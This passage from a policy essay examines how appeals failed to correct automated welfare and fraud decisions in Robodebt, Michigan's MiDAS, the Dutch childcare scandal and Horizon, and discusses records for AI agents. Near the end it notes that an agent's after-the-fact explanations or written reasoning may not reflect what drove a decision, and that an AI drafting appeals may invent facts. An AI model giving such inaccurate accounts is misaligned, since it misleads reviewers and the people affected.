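Here "notice" means that the person learns of the decision and realises it may be wrong. The next term is the chance that someone who notices then appeals, and the last is the chance that the appeal succeeds. All three refer only to wrong decisions.

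Suppose 40 per cent of people wronged by a decision notice the error, 10 per cent of those appeal, and 70 per cent of the appeals succeed. Appeals then correct 2.8 per cent of the wrong decisions. A reviewer who corrected every wrong decision that was appealed would raise that only to 4 per cent. If everyone who noticed an error appealed, the original reviewer would correct 28 per cent. A deployer could therefore spend heavily on better reviewers and correct very few more errors. The 40 per cent figure is plausible. In Robodebt's 2015 pilots, about that share of people contacted the department after it wrote to them, though some who didn't respond may have read the letter.

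A low catch rate can still be enough to expose a systemic error. If an error affects $N$ decisions and appeals correct each of them with probability $c$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one correction is

$$1-(1-c)^N.$$

If each of 10,000 wrong decisions has a 0.1 per cent chance of being caught on appeal, the chance of catching at least one is above 99.99 per cent. But appeals would correct only about ten of them, and some 9,990 people would still have to pay unless the deployer looked for similar cases. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) draws a similar distinction, concluding that Australia has restored adequate ways of correcting individual decisions but has neglected systemic harm.

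### How many Robodebts the tribunal corrected

If all 794,000 debts that Carney counts were wrong, the 431 decisions questioning averaging corrected 0.054 per cent of them, or about five in every 10,000. Carney gives the same rounded figure in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), but as the share of debts the tribunal dealt with. That share is about seven in 10,000, including the 114 decisions that accepted averaging.

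The responsible minister, Shorten, gave parliament a slightly lower count in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He cited 424 cases in which the tribunal had found averaging wrong for all or part of a debt. He may have been using a narrower definition than the one behind the 431, which covers any decision that questioned the method. The difference hardly matters, since his number gives a share of 0.053 per cent. Carney also mentions 220 rulings of illegality. This figure is probably lower because only some of the 431 decisions held averaging unlawful. In others, the tribunal may not have accepted that the department had calculated the debt correctly.

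The 0.05 per cent is only a rough estimate of the catch rate. It leaves out any debts that Centrelink corrected on internal review, and including them would raise it. It also counts every ruling against the department as a correction, although the department could recalculate a debt and still find that the person owed something. And some of the 794,000 debts were presumably right, at least in part. Even with these adjustments, the rate would probably still be low. If a quarter of the debts had been correct, the tribunal would have caught fewer than one in 1,000 of the rest.

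Appeals corrected few debts mainly because few cases reached the tribunal. Its members ruled against the department in 79 per cent of their decisions on averaging. Even if they had done so every time, they would have corrected only seven debts in 10,000. The Attorney-General's Department records that Holmes judged Robodebt to be a systemic failure "on which the availability of individual recourse to review could make no impression". This fairly describes how little relief appeals brought to the people affected.

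The same appeals were ample as a source of information, because the tribunal was almost certain to see the flaw. At the rate of 431 in 794,000, a batch of 20,000 debts would lead to about 11 adverse rulings, and the chance of none would be about one in 50,000. At the peak in late 2016, the department was sending out 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, it had raised averaged debts against 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system. On that basis, one week's letters would produce about 15,000 debts and eight adverse rulings.

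This calculation assumes that every debt had the same small, independent chance of leading to an adverse ruling, and that the average for the whole scheme applied from the start. Neither assumption is quite realistic, because press coverage and help from lawyers probably produced clusters of appeals, and the earliest recipients had less of both. But the conclusion holds even with a good deal of error. If the rate had been ten times lower, 20,000 debts would still have had about a two-in-three chance of producing at least one adverse ruling. A more demanding assumption is that somebody reads the rulings together and notices their common cause, which would be hard if eleven rulings sat in separate files in eleven different offices.

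Appeals are also slow. *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (The Guardian, 2017) quotes a person who described a lag of at least six to eight months for Robodebt cases. An agency that sent 20,000 letters a week for six months would have sent 520,000 before it learned anything from the tribunal. By late January 2017, more than a month before Carney's first ruling, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people. A smaller launch of about 5,500 debts would have had a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one adverse ruling, and would have given the same warning with much less harm to the people involved.

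Appeals reveal less when an AI agent's errors have many different causes. Suppose an agent makes 20,000 wrong decisions with 200 different causes, each responsible for 100 decisions. At Robodebt's rate, there would still be about 11 successful appeals, but each cause would have only about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any of them. The deployer would learn that something was wrong with the agent but would not discover most of the causes.

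### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

When critics attacked Robodebt, a spokeswoman for the Department of Human Services replied that the tribunal had set aside less than 0.1 per cent of the reviews completed with a debt. According to YourLifeChoices, she added that people could give the tribunal fresh evidence that might lead it to change a decision. Both statements may well be true, but neither is evidence that the debts were correct.

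A hypothetical agency makes 100,000 adverse decisions a year, of which 2 per cent are wrong. Of the 2,000 people with a wrong decision, 5 per cent appeal, and 70 per cent of those win. Of the other 98,000 people, 0.5 per cent appeal, and all of them lose. The agency therefore loses 70 of 590 appeals, so its overturn rate, the share of decided appeals in which the decision changes, is 12 per cent.

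The table compares this agency with one that makes ten times as many errors, and with the same agency after it has made it much easier to appeal.

| | Original agency | Ten times as many errors | Easier appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Wronged people who appeal | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Successful appeals | 70 | 70 | 280 |
| Unfounded appeals | 490 | 490 | 4,900 |
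| Overturn rate | 12% | 12% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 3.5% | 0.35% | 14% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 1,930 | 19,930 | 1,720 |

The original agency and the much worse one have the same number of appeals and the same overturn rate, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at their appeals. Both could also truthfully announce that successful appeals amounted to only 0.07 per cent of decisions. When the original agency makes appealing easier, its overturn rate falls by more than half because many more people with hopeless cases appeal, yet it corrects four times as many errors. A manager who had to keep the overturn rate within a target would learn nothing useful from it and might be tempted to settle strong cases before they were decided.

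Real overturn rates are open to the same misreading. Between March 2016 and March 2017, the tribunal changed 40 per cent of the Centrelink debt decisions appealed to it, setting aside 960 and varying 132 out of 2,699. According to The Guardian, most of these decisions probably predated Robodebt. The 40 per cent figure can't be applied to all Centrelink debts, because people who appeal are not a random sample of people with debts. They may have better evidence, larger debts or more help. The corresponding figure was 79 per cent among the tribunal's decisions on averaging, where the catch rate was roughly 0.05 per cent. A high overturn rate is a reason to investigate, but errors may also be common where the rate is low.

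To estimate the error rate, an agency has to re-examine a random sample of all its adverse decisions, including those that nobody has disputed. In a thorough check of 1,000 decisions, the original agency in the table would expect to find about 20 errors and the much worse one about 200, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. The reviewers would need to contact the people concerned, because rereading the file would miss errors that only those people can see. Multiplying the sample's error rate by the total number of adverse decisions estimates how many are wrong, and dividing the number of successful appeals by that estimate gives the catch rate.

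## Why most people affected never appealed

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that between October 2013 and August 2015, appeals had resolved 4,955 cases in which it had found fraud. Nobody had appealed in another 62,784 cases. The agency reviewed all of these and reversed 43,928 of the findings, or 70 per cent, according to MIRS News Service. Even if every appeal succeeded, appeals corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

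That is far higher than Robodebt's five in 10,000, although the Robodebt figure leaves out internal review. It is still low, given that the state had accused these people of fraud and they had, on paper, many ways to object. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed five ways. They could ask the agency to reconsider, appeal to an administrative law judge, request a rehearing, go to an appeals commission and finally go to a state court.

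### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The findings came from the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared what claimants and employers had reported. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system ran on logic trees, or chains of if-then rules, that the agency had written.

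When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen online correspondence and 14 if they had chosen paper. MiDAS could not establish what anyone intended, but it classified claimants who missed the deadline as having deliberately misled the agency. It did the same to claimants who replied in time but chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they stated that they had not meant to give false information.

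It then sent notices demanding the overpaid benefit and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If nobody appealed within 30 days, it sent a demand for payment, and the agency could then take the money from tax refunds and wages. The agency could therefore take money from someone who had never seen the questionnaire or the notices.

A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to make clear that the questionnaire was about fraud and to state the possible penalty. It had also suggested that an examiner review each decision the system recommended. Instead, the agency introduced a questionnaire that gave less information than the old one and no longer warned people that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud. But CSG also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, and to spread earnings evenly over time, much as Robodebt did, when neither the employer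 nor the claimant supplied usable figures.

The agency's later review reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. An often-quoted figure of 93 per cent (Associated Press, 2017) comes from an earlier review, made public in December 2016. The agency reversed 44 per cent of the 22,589 findings in cases that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. Human involvement may have prevented some errors, but the two groups of cases may also have differed from the start. Staff who made fraud findings used the same logic trees as the computer.

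Most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but they had not intended to commit fraud. The agency's error was mainly in accusing and penalizing them, and the penalty was usually the larger part of the bill. The agency demanded $34,475 from Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff in the federal case, including a $28,380 penalty. Some other claimants had not been overpaid. Their employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that the claimants had not earned those wages in the weeks for which they claimed benefits.

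The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned its director that the system was finding fraud too often. That November, the US Department of Labor formally concluded that the practice broke federal rules. In a court settlement, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the findings, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identified. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

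Compensation took much longer. The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could sue the state for damages over such a breach of their constitutional rights. A $20 million settlement followed, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced payments for the first quarter of 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

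### Notices that never arrived or did not explain

Many people didn't appeal because they didn't know there was a decision to appeal. Cahoo had stopped collecting benefits in June 2013, and the agency posted its questionnaire to her online account the following May. It emailed to tell her to check the account, but she admitted that she sometimes deleted its emails because she was no longer claiming. Teddy Broe, a plaintiff in the state case, had also stopped using his account. He appealed about nine months after the decision, and the agency rejected his appeal as too late. It later reconsidered, decided in his favour and returned the money it had taken from his tax refunds.

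Mailed notices were no more reliable. Kristen Mendyk's went to a house she had left, and she said she learned of the fraud findings only when she tried to claim again in 2017. She accepted that she should have kept her address up to date. But several of the agency's letters to her came back as undeliverable between late 2014 and October 2016, so it had good reason to know that it was not reaching her. It could evidently reach her employer, because it was taking money from her wages for most of that time.

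These failures were likely because MiDAS and Robodebt both looked back over several years. An earlier opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS searching claims from the previous six years, so it sent questionnaires to people whose benefits had ended, and sometimes failed to send them at all. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, Amy Schneider's summary for the welfare-rights body Economic Justice Australia, reports that many people did not know they had a Robodebt debt because they had moved, or no longer received payments and so had no reason to check their government inbox.

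Even when a notice arrived, it could give the recipient too little information to dispute the decision. Robodebt's letters did not explain why a debt existed or how the department had calculated it. MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the claimant, and the other accused her of misleading it, but neither said why the agency believed she had done so on purpose. The notices mentioned the 30-day limit, but not that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason, which somebody like Broe needed to know. In April 2016 a state audit found that the agency had to explain its fraud accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

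Judges disagreed about how much these faults mattered in law. In a later ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, in 2021, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the forms had not adequately told people they were accused of fraud. Two years later the Sixth Circuit ruled that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the claims. By then only four plaintiffs remained, and the agency had sent each of them notices, with 30 days to object, before it took any money. The court found that no earlier case had clearly established that the forms were unconstitutional, and it did not decide whether they were. A deployer's lawyers may therefore advise that a notice is legally defensible even if hardly anybody acts on it.

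### Finding someone to ask

People who see that a decision is wrong usually try to talk to someone before they file anything. For some periods, Robodebt's letters had no phone number. Recipients who went to a Centrelink office or found a number to call often still could not resolve the matter, and the department hired short-term staff who did not know enough to handle their questions. Schneider adds that Centrelink refused to review some debts unless people first supplied payslips or bank statements.

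The Dutch system was just as hard to reach. Local social services had no authority over the childcare allowance, and parents could complain only through a telephone call centre. The Venice Commission reports that, from 2013, staff apparently had internal instructions not to help the parents concerned.

In Michigan nobody needed to give such an order. People who called the collections unit about appeals had to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. The head of the unit also had no power to stop collection. An AI agent that answers the phone at any hour could easily reproduce this arrangement. It would remove the wait, but callers would gain little unless the agent could register an appeal or transfer them to someone able to change the decision.

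### Internal review as a compulsory first step

Australians who want to challenge a benefit decision must go through internal review before they can take it to the tribunal. An authorised review officer, who had no part in the original decision, can change it. People can also ask a subject matter expert at Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, to explain the decision. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* cites evidence that the agency refused some people a formal review or diverted them to a less formal reassessment. Others received conflicting information about their rights.

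There is a good case for starting inside the agency, which holds the file and can correct an obvious mistake without a hearing. But the law sets no deadline for deciding a review. Services Australia aims to finish 70 per cent of formal reviews within 49 days, so it could meet its target and leave the other 30 per cent waiting indefinitely. National Legal Aid (2025) told the council that some decisions take years and proposed a limit of 90 days. Basic Rights Queensland, which advises people on benefits, reported that its clients waited six months or more.

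Services Australia publishes no figures on how many people ask for internal review, how long they wait or how many succeed. Without these figures, nobody can tell from the tribunal's caseload whether internal review works. Suppose 1,000 people with wrong decisions ask for internal review. If the review corrects 850 of the decisions and the other 150 people all appeal to the tribunal, it receives 150 cases. If the review corrects only 400 and 450 of the remaining 600 people give up, the tribunal still receives 150 cases.

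Figures from later stages suggest that many people give up. The old tribunal, replaced in October 2024, offered two rounds of review. In 2022–23 it received 7,433 first-round applications about social security payments and changed 1,954 decisions. About 5,500 people did not get what they asked for, but only 952 applied for the second round. Second-round reviews changed the decision in 287 of the cases that recipients had brought, or 30 per cent. The comparison is rough, because cases received in one year may finish in the next. Those who went on probably also had better cases than those who stopped. But if even one in ten of those who stopped would have won, about 450 people with a winning case gave up, more than the 287 who won in the second round.

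The Administrative Review Council, which advises the government on administrative review, is considering whether to recommend deadlines. Its *Social Security Inquiry* page set 30 June 2026 as the date for its report, but *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026) records that members were still discussing the steps needed to finish it.

In Britain, the Immigration Act 2014 removed the right to appeal to the immigration tribunal against various types of decision, and the Home Office replaced those appeals with its own internal review. An applicant who loses the review cannot then appeal to the tribunal. According to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of administrative reviews*, the aim was a proportionate and cheaper way to resolve caseworking errors.

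### Delay, lack of help and fear

People who contest a decision have to keep the dispute going, often while short of money. The Dutch parliamentary committee found that the tax authority took far too long to deal with parents' objections in the CAF 11 case. In Michigan, the number of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Deb Fragel, who helped claimants there, described people taking time off work to attend hearings in person, only to have the case dismissed.

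Legal help could make a large difference, but benefit claimants seldom have it. The Australian council cites evidence that they were the people most likely to appear before the old tribunal without a lawyer. Someone without a lawyer has to work out which facts matter and then prove them. A person with a disability, poor English or nowhere to live may find that impossible within the time allowed. Under Robodebt, markers on people's files were supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or get them more help, but staff applied the markers inconsistently and they often lapsed.

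Fear and shame also kept people from appealing. Evidence to an Australian Senate inquiry described the appeals process as intimidating and emotionally harrowing. Many Robodebt recipients already felt ashamed, and private debt collectors had incentives to mention everything Centrelink could do to people who did not pay. Some people felt pressured to borrow money or draw on their retirement savings to clear debts they might not have owed. The department's accounts record a debt paid out of fear the same way as a debt the person accepted.

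### Appeals written with AI

Robodebt and MiDAS show which barriers to appeal a chatbot would lower, but not how many more people would appeal with its help, because both ended before claimants could ask a chatbot to draft an appeal. A claimant who photographed Michigan's two identically titled notices could get an explanation of the difference and a draft protest within minutes. An AI system might also tell her about late appeals, which the notices did not mention. If she let an AI agent read her email, it might notice the kind of alert that Cahoo deleted.

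It could not have done anything about the letters that went to Mendyk's old address, and it can't produce a payslip the claimant no longer has. If it invents a fact or a court ruling to fill the gap, the reviewer has to spend time discovering this and may then doubt the parts that are true.

AI mainly affects the cost of appealing. In the earlier example, appealing meant losing a day's pay of €120, so an appeal with a 70 per cent chance of success was worthwhile only if more than about €170 was at stake. If AI cuts the work to an hour, worth €15, that threshold falls to about €21, and many errors that were too small to dispute become worth disputing. But the threshold for someone with only a 5 per cent chance also falls, from €2,400 to €300, so many more people with weak cases will appeal.

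If nothing else changes, these appeals will swamp the reviewers whom people with serious cases need. In the earlier table, making it easier to appeal raised the number of appeals from 590 to 5,300 a year, and 400 of the 5,300 came from people with a wrong decision. Suppose the tribunal can hear 1,000 cases a year. It could hear all of the original 590 and correct 70 errors. If it instead hears the first 1,000 of the 5,300 to arrive, about 75 will come from people with a wrong decision, and it will correct about 53 errors. Easier appeals would therefore reduce the number of errors corrected, and a tenant with no rent support might wait behind thousands of hopeless claims.

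However, the tribunal could start with people whose payments have stopped, instead of hearing cases in order of arrival, and have somebody read every appeal briefly to pick out the most promising. At 20 minutes each, reading 5,300 appeals would take about 1,770 hours, or roughly one full-time post. If the 1,000 cases chosen included 300 of the 400 people with a wrong decision, the tribunal would correct 210 errors, three times as many as before appeals became easier.

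With this kind of sorting, 100 people with a good case would not get a hearing that year. If the agency did the sorting, it could also turn people away much as Australians described. Tribunal staff would be a safer choice, and they could send a random sample of rejected appeals to a full hearing to estimate how many good cases they were missing.

How much a tribunal needs to filter appeals depends on how often the agency is wrong. In the example, only 2 per cent of adverse decisions were wrong, so most additional appeals would fail. In Michigan, judges would have faced 62,784 more cases if everyone who accepted a fraud finding had appealed. The agency later concluded that 70 per cent of those findings were wrong, and judges were upholding only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that reached them. Making it harder to appeal would have shortened the queue only by leaving more people with penalties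 they did not owe. The agency could have shortened it more fairly by withdrawing the findings, as it eventually did.

Long waits also have causes other than the number of appeals. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, first-round social security applications to the old Australian tribunal fell by a third, from 13,013 to 8,740, but the median time to finish a case rose from 9 weeks to 15. The tribunal blamed the loss of experienced members in a technically difficult area. It also had trouble planning its work because it could get only limited data from Services Australia.

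## Who has to prove what

An appeal that reaches a reviewer can still fail because the evidence no longer exists. The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing, and the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence has to be. In most civil disputes, a fact counts as proved if it is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

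Suppose an agency suspects that 100 former claimants were overpaid. Fifty were and 50 were not, and wage records survive for 60 per cent of each group. If the agency has to prove its case, it recovers money from 30 people, another 20 keep money they should repay, and nobody pays a false debt. If the claimants have to disprove the debt, all 50 who were overpaid must repay, but 20 who owe nothing must also pay. Either rule produces 20 wrong results. But an agency that can order employers to hand over payroll data can usually find more of the missing records than a former casual worker can, and it has a reason to look for them only if it bears the burden of proof.

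### How Robodebt reversed the burden

Centrelink used to investigate mismatches with tax data itself, but Robodebt treated them as debts unless the person disproved them, as Carney explained in the legal magazine LSJ. He wrote for AUSPUBLAW that only 7 per cent of mismatches led to debts under the old practice, but for the tax-policy blog Austaxpolicy he gave 7 per cent as the share of matches in which Centrelink obtained fortnightly pay records at all. The second account seems more likely, since the agency had the staff to review only a small share of matches fully. If it is right, nobody knows how many of the other 93 per cent were false alarms. Either way, Robodebt raised debts from mismatches that Centrelink would previously have investigated or left alone.

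Few people could meet the new demand. Until late 2016, Centrelink's website advised people to keep payslips for only six months, yet the debts went back as far as 2010. Many of the employers had closed or would not cooperate. By October 2018 the department had raised 409,572 debts, of which it had reduced 29,888 and wiped 14,621, according to LSJ. These corrections covered about 11 per cent of the debts and outnumbered the tribunal decisions that questioned averaging by roughly a hundred to one, so most corrections happened inside the department. The figures do not separate the remaining people who owed the money from those who simply had no payslips.

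Parliament had not changed the law, and the government cited this in its defence, saying that Robodebt had not altered how it assessed income or calculated debts. Carney's reply begins with the Social Security Act 1991, under which a debt exists only if a provision of the law creates one, and none creates a debt from a mismatch. The agency has to show that it paid someone more than they were entitled to, and under the Act that entitlement is calculated fortnight by fortnight. People can also carry forward part of their unused income allowance from a fortnight when they earn little to a later one when they earn more, so the order in which they earned the money affects their entitlement.

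An average contains none of this information. Carney compares it to dividing a year's rainfall by 26 to work out how much fell in a particular fortnight. In *McDonald* (1984), the Full Federal Court held that the agency must bring some proof of a debt. In *Briginshaw* (1938), the High Court warned against accepting inexact proof or indirect inference for a serious allegation, and Carney considers an allegation of debt serious enough for that warning to apply. He concludes that if the agency cannot produce adequate evidence, there is no debt in law and the person has nothing to disprove.

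Carney goes a little too far in also writing that an average is no more use as evidence than the words of a football club's theme song. Suppose a woman was on benefit all year and reported A$300 a fortnight, or A$7,800, while her employers reported A$13,000. If the employers are right, she left out A$5,200, but the total does not show how much she owes, because that depends on when she earned the money. Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. If she left out A$200 every fortnight, she owes A$2,600. If she earned the missing A$5,200 in a single fortnight, she owes only that fortnight's benefit of A$400. The total is therefore a good reason to ask for her payslips, but a poor basis for calculating her debt.

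Reversing the burden of proof can be lawful. Australian tax law makes taxpayers disprove a tax assessment, as Carney acknowledges. Parliament could have written a similar rule for benefits and told people in advance how long to keep their records. Instead, the department reversed the burden by changing a letter and a computer program.

### Complete proof and missing files in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority paid the childcare allowance as a provisional advance, so a parent who had already spent it still had to prove she was entitled to it, as an applicant would. The authority therefore did not need to reverse the burden of proof.

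According to the Venice Commission, the authority also demanded complete proof under the "all or nothing" rule, even from parents who had acted in good faith. A parent who could prove 95 per cent of her contribution was no better off than one who could prove none of it. Because the authority paid the allowance in advance, it was reasonable for it to ask parents for receipts, but that did not justify ignoring the receipts they had.

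When parents went to court, the authority seems to have withheld general instructions from the case files it gave to the courts, according to a Venice Commission footnote. If so, a judge could have mistaken a standing policy for an official's assessment of one parent's paperwork. The burden of proof offers little protection here, because it only determines who loses when evidence is missing. The agency must also have a duty to disclose the evidence it has, including evidence that harms its case.

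The authority also mishandled its own legal advice. In 2017 its chief legal adviser wrote a memo describing serious problems in the benefit system. Nobody filed it where it belonged, and parliament received the full text only in December 2020.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Britain's Post Office began introducing the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have, and the Post Office expected the subpostmaster who ran the branch to make up any shortfall. Many of these shortfalls did not exist. According to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*, the Post Office threatened people with prosecution to make them pay anyway, and it could prosecute them itself without involving the police.

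English courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless somebody showed otherwise. When subpostmasters went on trial, this presumption could establish a disputed fact without any evidence, weakening the protection they should have had from the criminal standard of proof.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer record inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1995 the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law, consulted on replacing this rule. The Post Office's criminal lawyers supported the change and called the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the presumption that computers operate properly replaced it the following year.

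Before Horizon, courts convicted about six subpostmasters or their staff a year. Between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette, they convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, or over 50 a year. Nothing suggests that the people who ran post offices had become that much more dishonest.

In theory, a defendant can rebut the presumption just by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. But subpostmasters were not computer experts or forensic accountants, as the Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out. They could see that a figure was wrong, but the evidence of why lay inside a system they did not control. Their position was much like that of a Centrelink recipient without payslips, but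 they also risked prison.

Subpostmasters had to sue as a group to establish in the High Court, in December 2019, that computer errors had caused shortfalls for which the Post Office blamed them. The courts and later the government overturned hundreds of convictions. A public inquiry has since made recommendations, and the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a public dashboard of them, last updated in October 2026.

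The dispute over Capture, a program that Post Office branches used before Horizon, shows how missing evidence can burden the people challenging a decision. When Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, first raised the matter, the Post Office had no information on Capture, and campaigners had to piece together how it worked from its users. He told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was nevertheless opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal. The convicted person had died, and her elderly husband was still waiting for the result.

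### Where reform stands

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice consulted on whether to change the presumption. It proposed that any change should cover material that software generates, including AI output, but not material that a device only records, such as text messages. The consultation closed that April. Almost a year later, Beamish said he thought the government had found the subject too hard.

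In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot met the minister and got the impression that the minister was determined to use court rules instead of legislation. He asked her to consider the rules for civil courts too (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Baroness Chakrabarti*, 2026). Disputes over debts and refused claims seldom involve a criminal trial, so a change limited to criminal courts would do little for most people who challenge an automated decision.

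The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members approved draft rules on computer evidence, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had raised the issue. Members also worried about the consequences of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft as a way to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, so the draft would probably leave the presumption in place. The draft concerned the hearsay part of the rules, which the committee did not change when it next amended the rules in *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*.

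Even section 69 would suit an AI agent poorly, because its test is whether the computer was operating properly. That test works for an accounting program that adds up figures, but an agent built on a language model can run without any technical fault and still misread a payslip. A tribunal would need to know how often the agent makes that kind of mistake on payslips.

A US proposal comes closer to this by treating some machine output as an opinion that somebody has to justify. A committee report published by US Courts (2025) sets out a draft rule for output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. If a party offered such output without an expert witness, it would have to meet the legal requirements for expert testimony. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

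### Records and explanations of what an agent did

An AI agent refused the tenant's claim for rent support because of an outdated payroll record. Suppose she has sent the city a letter from her former employer confirming that the weekend job ended, and the agent has rejected the letter as inadequate. She appeals, and the city gives the same file back to the agent, which rejects the letter again.

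The second rejection proves little, because agents built on language models may give different answers to the same question. If the agent would reject her letter in 60 per cent of runs, a single rerun will probably produce the same result. Even ten rejections in a row would leave some doubt, because an agent that accepted the letter one time in ten would still produce ten straight rejections 35 per cent of the time.

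By the time of the appeal, the city's supplier may also have replaced the model. A rerun would then show only how the new model handles the letter, not why the old one rejected it. The rejection also depended on the agent's instructions and on what it found in the payroll file that day, and either may have changed since.

The city therefore needs a record made at the time of the decision. It should include the model version, the instructions, a copy of each document as it was when the agent opened it, every action the agent took and everything it wrote. With this record, a reviewer can establish that the agent opened the letter, rejected it and sent the refusal two seconds later.

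An explanation that the city generates after she complains is not part of that record. If an official asks the model why it rejected the letter, the model produces new text, which may be plausible without being true. If the official gave the same letter to a different model, told it that the city had accepted the letter, and asked why, that model would probably produce a fluent answer too.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the city can save that text, but the reasons in it may not be what led to the rejection. Suppose the model wrote that the problem was a missing date. The city can add a date, change nothing else and run the agent several times. If the agent rejects the letter just as often, the missing date probably made little difference. If it accepts the letter when the tenant's surname is changed, the city has found a much more serious problem that was missing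 from the written reasoning.

Even a perfect record can't prove that the tenant earned €2,150, only that the agent read that figure in the payroll file. The Post Office made the mistake of treating a figure in Horizon as proof that money was missing from a branch.

### Stewart's proposed right to test the system

In March 2026 Stewart proposed letting affected people run such tests themselves. Someone who received an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. She could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her file and see how the result changed, without seeing the model's code or training data. The organisation would have to use the same version of the model that made the decision and keep its logs for three years. If it lost the evidence, that would count against it, as it can in court when a party fails to preserve relevant documents.

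Stewart imagines a 58-year-old job applicant who scores 0.42 in a hiring system that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. She would then have grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference, though she would not automatically get the job or an interview. She could produce this evidence within days and without a lawyer, whereas getting documents through a lawsuit can take years.

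Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the disputes that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, or 93 per cent. People without access succeeded in one of 11, and that success was due to public outcry rather than evidence. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. The four people who received a detailed explanation but no access to evidence all lost.

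Stewart recognises that these figures cannot show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people may drop a case once the evidence goes against them. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups brought 85 of the resolved cases and had access in every one. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claim was general. This adds to the problem because people with specific claims tend to have stronger cases to begin with. One researcher also did all the coding. The figures are consistent with people needing evidence to win, which few would dispute, but they don't measure how many more would win if they had a right to that evidence.

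The proposal would work best for a model that always gives the same score to the same file. With a less consistent agent, 50 tests may not be enough. Suppose an agent rejects letters from people with one surname 60 per cent of the time and identical letters from people with another surname 40 per cent of the time. An applicant who ran 25 tests on each name would find a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. She might also see the result change by chance and blame the surname. That would still help her appeal, since a decision that changes for no reason deserves another look, but finding the cause would take many more tests, which the city could run far more easily than she could.

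### If the deployer cannot produce its evidence

Carney's argument leads to a stricter rule than Stewart's. A decision to take something from a person fails if the deployer cannot produce evidence for it. Under this rule, the student with the Robodebt bill of A$2,860 would owe nothing until Centrelink obtained records of her fortnightly pay, and a subpostmaster would not have to repay a shortfall that appeared only in Horizon.

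The rule has to work differently for people who apply for something. If the city loses the agent's log, the refusal should not stand, but the tenant should not automatically receive rent support. The city should decide again, and she should still have to show that she earns €1,900. Otherwise any record-keeping failure would entitle people to money regardless of their income.

The obvious objection in debt cases is that a rule protecting people without records also protects those who destroyed theirs to hide fraud. Someone who worked for cash may be the only person who knows what she earned. The agency can require her to answer questions and hand over what she has, and a tribunal can hold a refusal against her. The tribunal should not hold the loss of payslips against her if the agency advised her to keep them for only six months. Some people will still get away with fraud, like some of the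 20 in the opening example who kept money they should have repaid. Australia's Royal Commission heard that welfare fraud was minuscule, which makes this easier to accept than ministers suggested at the time.

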